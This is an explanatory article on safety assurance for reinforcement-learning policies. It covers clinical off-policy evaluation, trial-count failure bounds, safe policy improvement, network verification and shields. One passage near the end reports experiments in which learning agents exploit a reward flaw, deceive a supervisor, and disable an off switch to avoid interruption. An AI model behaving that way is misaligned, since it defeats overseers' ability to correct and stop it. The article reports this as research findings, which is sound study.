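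Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. She took it as support for the earlier vasopressin use that guidelines already favour. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use.

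### Two studies from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a dueling double DQN on records from 50,021 operations. Every 15 minutes it recommends fluid and vasopressor doses to prevent low blood pressure and later kidney injury. Its state includes the total dose of each drug given so far. Leaving this information out had distorted the earlier sepsis policies. The model matched the doctors' vasopressor dose in 69% of decisions and on average recommended less of both drugs than the doctors gave.

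The learned policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors', but the researchers had changed the importance weights to make long-run estimates more stable. To the extent that this change evens out the weights, it also pulls the estimate towards the average result of the doctors' own decisions.

The team also tried a different reward that favoured steady blood pressure, but rejected it because higher returns were associated with more kidney injury. Comparing only estimated returns, without checking them against an outcome that matters in itself, would not have revealed the problem.

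In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose daily doses of glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs. This method is designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions that are rare in the data. However, the study excluded patients with no record of receiving glucocorticoids, so its data cannot show how patients fare without them, even though the learned policy recommends them less often than doctors gave them.

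The researchers estimated the value of each policy by fitted Q-evaluation, which also relies on bootstrapped targets. In their main database, the estimates were 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors' policy. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the average final reward was about 0.23. One version of the reward added bonuses of up to 0.15 a day for improvements in SOFA score and blood sugar. Even if every patient had earned the full bonus for seven days, the average would have been 1.28, lower than both estimates.

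The doctors' score is therefore at least 0.56 too high, more than five times the difference between the two policies. Confounding cannot explain the excess, because the doctors' own policy produced these outcomes. The error must come from the fitted values or from how the evaluation handled rewards and the ends of stays. Any study of this kind could easily check its estimate for the doctors against the average return they actually obtained, and report the result.

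### Telling the sources of error apart

Few comparisons separate bootstrapping errors from other errors. One test would keep the records, state and reward the same but replace the bootstrapped targets with patients' observed returns. This would also change the target policy, because observed returns depend on what doctors did later. Using both kinds of target to evaluate the same fixed policy would avoid that problem. Simulating patients, as Lu and colleagues recommend, would also provide true values for checking the estimates. Researchers could then measure the effect of confounding separately by hiding severity from the learner while the simulated doctors still act on it.

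With real records, changing the state or the reward shows how much the policy depends on each, as in the sensitivity analysis and the surgical study. These changes cannot reveal a confounder that nobody recorded, but randomly assigning treatment can, because chance then decides who receives it.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that does not bootstrap. It finds similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under each of 12 treatments. On 6,928 new patients, its value was estimated by weighted importance sampling to be 2.97 above the doctors'. In patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 below the doctors', with a 95% interval from −6.24 to 1.38. The drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. Bootstrapping cannot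 have caused this drop, which is partial evidence that replacing the Q-learning target would not by itself make advice reliable in difficult cases.

The same researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for written descriptions of complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. Physicians made the best choice 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation from the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made the best choice 31.8% of the time.

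The physicians often replaced poor advice with a neighbouring dose, and a few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. An off-policy estimate assumes that physicians carry out every recommendation, so it does not predict what happens when they can adjust or reject the advice. The experiment measured the quality of decisions on paper and did not measure patient survival.

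## Assurance that does not depend on accurate values

The treatment studies relied on old records, but developers with a simulator or a test track can test a policy directly. They can freeze the policy, meaning they stop training it, then run it and count its failures. The count depends only on what the policy does, so it is valid even if every value estimate is wrong.

### Trials of a frozen policy

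Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of all trials. The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The same formula gives the earlier figure of 3,000 crash-free attempts for a bound of 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. At one minute each, three million trials would take more than five years.

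When some trials fail, developers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a bound of 0.1% from 3,000 to about 4,700.

A policy can meet a safety limit and still fail a statistical test of whether it does. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests policies against a 5% limit on violations, and notes that the upper bound on the violation rate will usually not fall below the limit for a policy whose true rate is 3–4%. With 200 trials, for example, a policy can have at most four violations and pass, and a policy with a true rate of 3.5% would pass only about 17% of the time. Failing the test therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe.

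The trials also have to be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this bound to policies whose inner workings are unknown, resets the simulator before each episode and draws a new starting state and new noise. Independence is harder to achieve with real robots, because trials may share a set-up or an operator, or follow one another without a break. For example, a thousand drives on one dry afternoon provide little evidence about how a policy performs on wet roads.

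Finally, the trials must not have been used to train or choose the policy. Suppose a team runs 3,000 trials on each of 20 policies, all of which fail once in a thousand trials on average. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the team picks that policy and reports only its trials, the stated confidence of 95% is wrong. New trials of the chosen policy would fix this.

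The bound applies to one policy, not to the algorithm that produced it. In the air mission study, each learning method had only three training runs, so any conclusion about a method rests on those three, however many times the researchers tested each policy.

### Improving on an existing policy

Trials can reveal a bad policy only after training. Safe policy improvement limits how far training can depart from a policy already in use, called the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a method, SPIBB, that changes the baseline only where the records are plentiful.

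The method counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. In the version for deep Q-networks, the training target follows the same rule. If $b$ is the baseline and $U$ the set of rarely recorded actions in the next state, the target is

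$$r + \gamma \sum_{a' \in U} b(a'|s')\,Q(s',a') + \gamma\Big(1 - \sum_{a' \in U} b(a'|s')\Big) \max_{a' \notin U} Q(s',a')$$

No recorded driver swerved at the junction. If the baseline never swerves, the estimate of +12 has zero weight and the target for the shortcut is the correct 4.5. If the baseline swerves one time in a hundred but the records contain no swerve, the target is $0.9 \times (0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 12)$, or about 4.6. The true value of following the baseline in B is about 3.6, so the target is still wrong, but the vehicle takes the long way.

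For a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; G$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $G$ is the improvement predicted by a model estimated from the records. The theorem assumes that the baseline is known and was used to collect the data.

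The guarantee is very loose at practical thresholds. One test used a grid with 25 states, four actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, with $\gamma = 0.95$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a threshold of 10 records for each state-action pair, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 181, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, used a threshold of 10 because it seemed to give the best compromise in experiments.

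The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning from the records sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that occurred only once or twice. SPIBB's policies almost always performed at least as well as the baseline.

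The researchers also trained DQNs to steer a simulated helicopter, using between 10,000 and 30,000 recorded transitions. The baseline came from a partly trained DQN. An ordinary DQN did significantly worse than this baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved the average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst tenth of runs from a threshold of 8. The theorem does not cover this version, because the helicopter's states are continuous and the researchers had to replace exact counts with a measure of how close the recorded states were.

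Under SPIBB's original rule, the new policy keeps the baseline's rare mistakes, so if the baseline swerves one time in a hundred, the new policy does too. The rule's guarantee also covers only average return, not how often the policy crashes. A variant of SPIBB can take rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline does. It did better in most tests but has no safety guarantee.

### Verifying a network over a set of inputs

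Formal verification can establish what a network does for every input in a range, including inputs that no trial or record has covered. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the basic problem as deciding whether any input in a given set makes a trained network produce a forbidden output. For a Q-network, a forbidden output might be any set of value estimates that ranks swerving above braking.

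One approach computes a range for each output. Suppose a network's estimate is $4 + 4x$ for braking and $1 + 4x$ for swerving, where the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The ranges are 4 to 8 for braking and 1 to 5 for swerving. They overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier then splits the input range at 0.5. In the lower half, the outputs range from 4 to 6 for braking and 1 to 3 for swerving. In the upper half, they range from 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Neither pair overlaps, which proves that braking always ranks first. The proof holds whether or not the estimates are close to the true values.

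Verifying a large network may require an enormous number of splits, and the general problem is NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs, while an approximate method took 0.3 seconds but covered only 90.5% of them. The Q-networks in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) had 2,560 adjustable parameters and at most six inputs, whereas the Atari network takes 28,224 numbers as input.

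The designer also has to choose which inputs and which property to check. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, point out that many earlier checks covered only small changes around a single state that an expert had to pick. Their tool compares two runs of the same network across a whole operating range. It can check, for instance, that a network controlling internet traffic never sends data faster when more data are being lost. The check doesn't require knowing the best action in any state, and it applies to a trained network whatever algorithm trained it.

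To establish that a sequence of decisions is safe, a verifier needs a model of how the world responds, because checking each decision separately is not enough. If the model has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can follow the policy through every state the policy can reach and calculate the probability of failure. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts this with simulation, which only estimates the probability from sampled paths. The accuracy of the result depends on the model. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, calculated exact survival probabilities for a sepsis policy, but they are exact only within a model built from about 17,000 patient records.

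### A highway controller

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) combined both kinds of proof for a simulated car on a single-lane highway. The car's network scores three actions (brake, keep the same speed or accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring one, as a deep Q-network would.

They first proved a rule for avoiding collisions with the car in front, however long the trip lasts. An action is allowed if the car could still stop in time afterwards, even if the one in front braked as hard as possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network makes one decision per second. Keeping the same speed requires a gap of more than 30 metres beyond the length of a car, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires more than 65 metres. The rule uses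 positions, speeds and braking power, but no learned values.

The team then searched for states where a network would break the rule even though the car could still avoid a crash. The first network broke it in many such states. For the second network, the team made emergency braking more common in training and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons.

| Result | First network | Second network |
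|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 trials behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Unsafe regions found by the verifier | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes reproduced in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced behind a braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The trials are not a like-for-like comparison, because the first car had to rely on its weakest guaranteed braking power. But the results for the second network show how testing differs from verification. A thousand trials without a crash put the failure rate below about 0.3% for starting conditions like those in the trials. The verifier searched for any unsafe state, however rare, and found thousands of unsafe regions. Both results can be correct, and the number of regions does not measure how often a car would enter one.

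Some of the reproduced crashes were false alarms. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the braking cases for the second network, the car crashed even with an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps.

### Shields

A rule that identifies unsafe actions can also block them while the policy is running. A shield keeps the policy's chosen action if the rule allows it and replaces it otherwise. With Q-learning, the replacement can be the allowed action with the highest estimated value, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The value estimates still affect how well the agent performs, but they no longer determine which actions count as safe.

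When Prebet and colleagues shielded their first network, crashes behind a braking car fell from 99.6% of trials to none, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. A shield can therefore make usable a network that verification has shown to be unsafe on its own.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already tested the idea on a DQN that learned to drive a small simulated car around a block. With the shield, the car never hit a wall and learned faster than without it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tested a shield on a modified version of MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The shield is meant to keep the car in a set of states from which it can stay safe with high probability. The table gives counts out of 30 runs.

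| Agent | Fully safe, no shield | Fully safe, shield | Reached goal, no shield | Reached goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| Sarsa | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

If the 30 safe runs were independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. A stronger guarantee has to come from the analysis behind the shield, and that analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features.

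All shields depend on a model, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that building one can take substantial effort. The model can also be wrong about something as basic as braking. The agents originally supplied for the highway study had a "brake" action that lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking set the target to 15, so the car sped up. The safety proof did not apply to those agents, so Prebet and colleagues trained new ones whose actions matched the written specification.

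Learning the model from experience avoids some of this work, but to improve the model, the agent may have to try actions that the shield would block. If a learned safety critic replaces the model, the critic's errors become errors in what the shield blocks. No shield can prevent a crash from a state where every action leads to one, so the highway proof excludes such starting states.

### When the agent does not act greedily

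Because Q-learning values assume greedy action, they can be exactly right for a greedy agent and wrong for the one that actually runs.

The cliff-walking exercise is a simple case. Suppose ten squares on the short route border the cliff, and the agent picks one of four directions at random one time in ten. It then has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge on each of those squares, or 22% over the whole route. If a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, the expected penalty is about 22. Sarsa's values include this penalty, but Q-learning's leave it out and are therefore too high for an agent that keeps making random moves.

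A shield or a human supervisor causes the same mismatch by changing the agent's actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proved that tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values for a world where nothing changes the agent's actions, assuming every action occurs infinitely often in every state.

If swerving at B really earned 12 but a supervisor always braked instead, the vehicle would still take the shortcut, even with perfectly accurate values. The shortcut's expected value would be 10.8, but the vehicle would receive 4.5, less than the 7.2 it would have earned by going the long way.

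In the original example, where swerving causes a crash, a shield that blocks swerving raises the return from −90 to 4.5, but the vehicle still takes the wrong route. The shield also prevents the one experience that would correct the estimate of +12. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the action the agent carried out, not only the one it proposed. This correctly assigns the reward of 5 to braking, but the maximum in the target can still select the blocked swerve. Leaving blocked actions out of the maximum gives the shortcut its correct value of 4.5.

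Langlois and Everitt use a supervised task to demonstrate an advantage of ignoring interventions. The agent chooses whether to perform the task in a simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor stops the real agent, which then receives −3.

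Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping it. A version of Sarsa that learns from the executed actions chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The third method, an evolution strategy, searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward. It did not exploit the flaw in the simulation but did in reality, which deceived the supervisor and earned a reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

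In one further test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while the same version of Sarsa disabled it. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky and Sarsa avoided it. Q-learning ignored the changes to its actions in both tests, which was desirable in the first and harmful in the second.

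Developers need to test the complete system as they intend to use it, including any shield, random exploration and human overrides. Prebet's first network never crashed in trials with its shield and almost always crashed without it. The air mission study evaluated each policy twice, once taking its most probable action and once drawing actions at random from its probabilities, and reported the results separately. Retraining the network, compressing it to fit smaller hardware or changing the shield's settings produces a new policy that needs its own evidence.

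### Humanoid and aerial robots

Some researchers try to guarantee safety during training as well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They used PPO, which adjusts a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values, but still relies on learned value estimates.

Before each update, their algorithm estimates how far the policy's expected cost is above or below its limit, and how that cost would change with each of the policy's weights. It then picks the update closest to the one that would most improve reward while keeping the estimated cost under control. If the first policy is safe, the theorem states that with high probability no policy during training exceeds the limit by more than

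$$\zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{\big(\sqrt{d}\,\xi + \varepsilon\big)^2}{M}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest bias in the cost estimate, $\xi$ is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, and $d$ is the number of weights. $M$ depends on the algorithm's settings and on how smoothly the cost changes with the weights. The sampling error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the agent runs more episodes, but the two bias terms do not. With 100,000 weights, a bias of 0.01 in each component makes $\sqrt{d}\,\xi$ about 3.2, and the bound squares this number.

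The number of episodes the theorem requires is also a problem. If no component of a single episode's gradient estimate exceeds 1, a sampling error of 0.1 with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates requires about 460 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement and that they have no tight limits on the biases from learned critics, repeated updates on the same data and other common shortcuts.

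Observed safety was still better than the guarantees. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer safety violations than under ordinary PPO. The drone kept a low violation rate throughout training, and on real hardware it avoided moving obstacles. For squatting, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, but the right penalty size depended heavily on the task.

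Testing one of the finished policies would not involve any of the bias terms. If test episodes lasted ten seconds, as the training episodes did, running 3,000 of them one after another would take a little over eight hours. If none contained a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on that policy's violation rate would be 0.1% per episode under the tested conditions.
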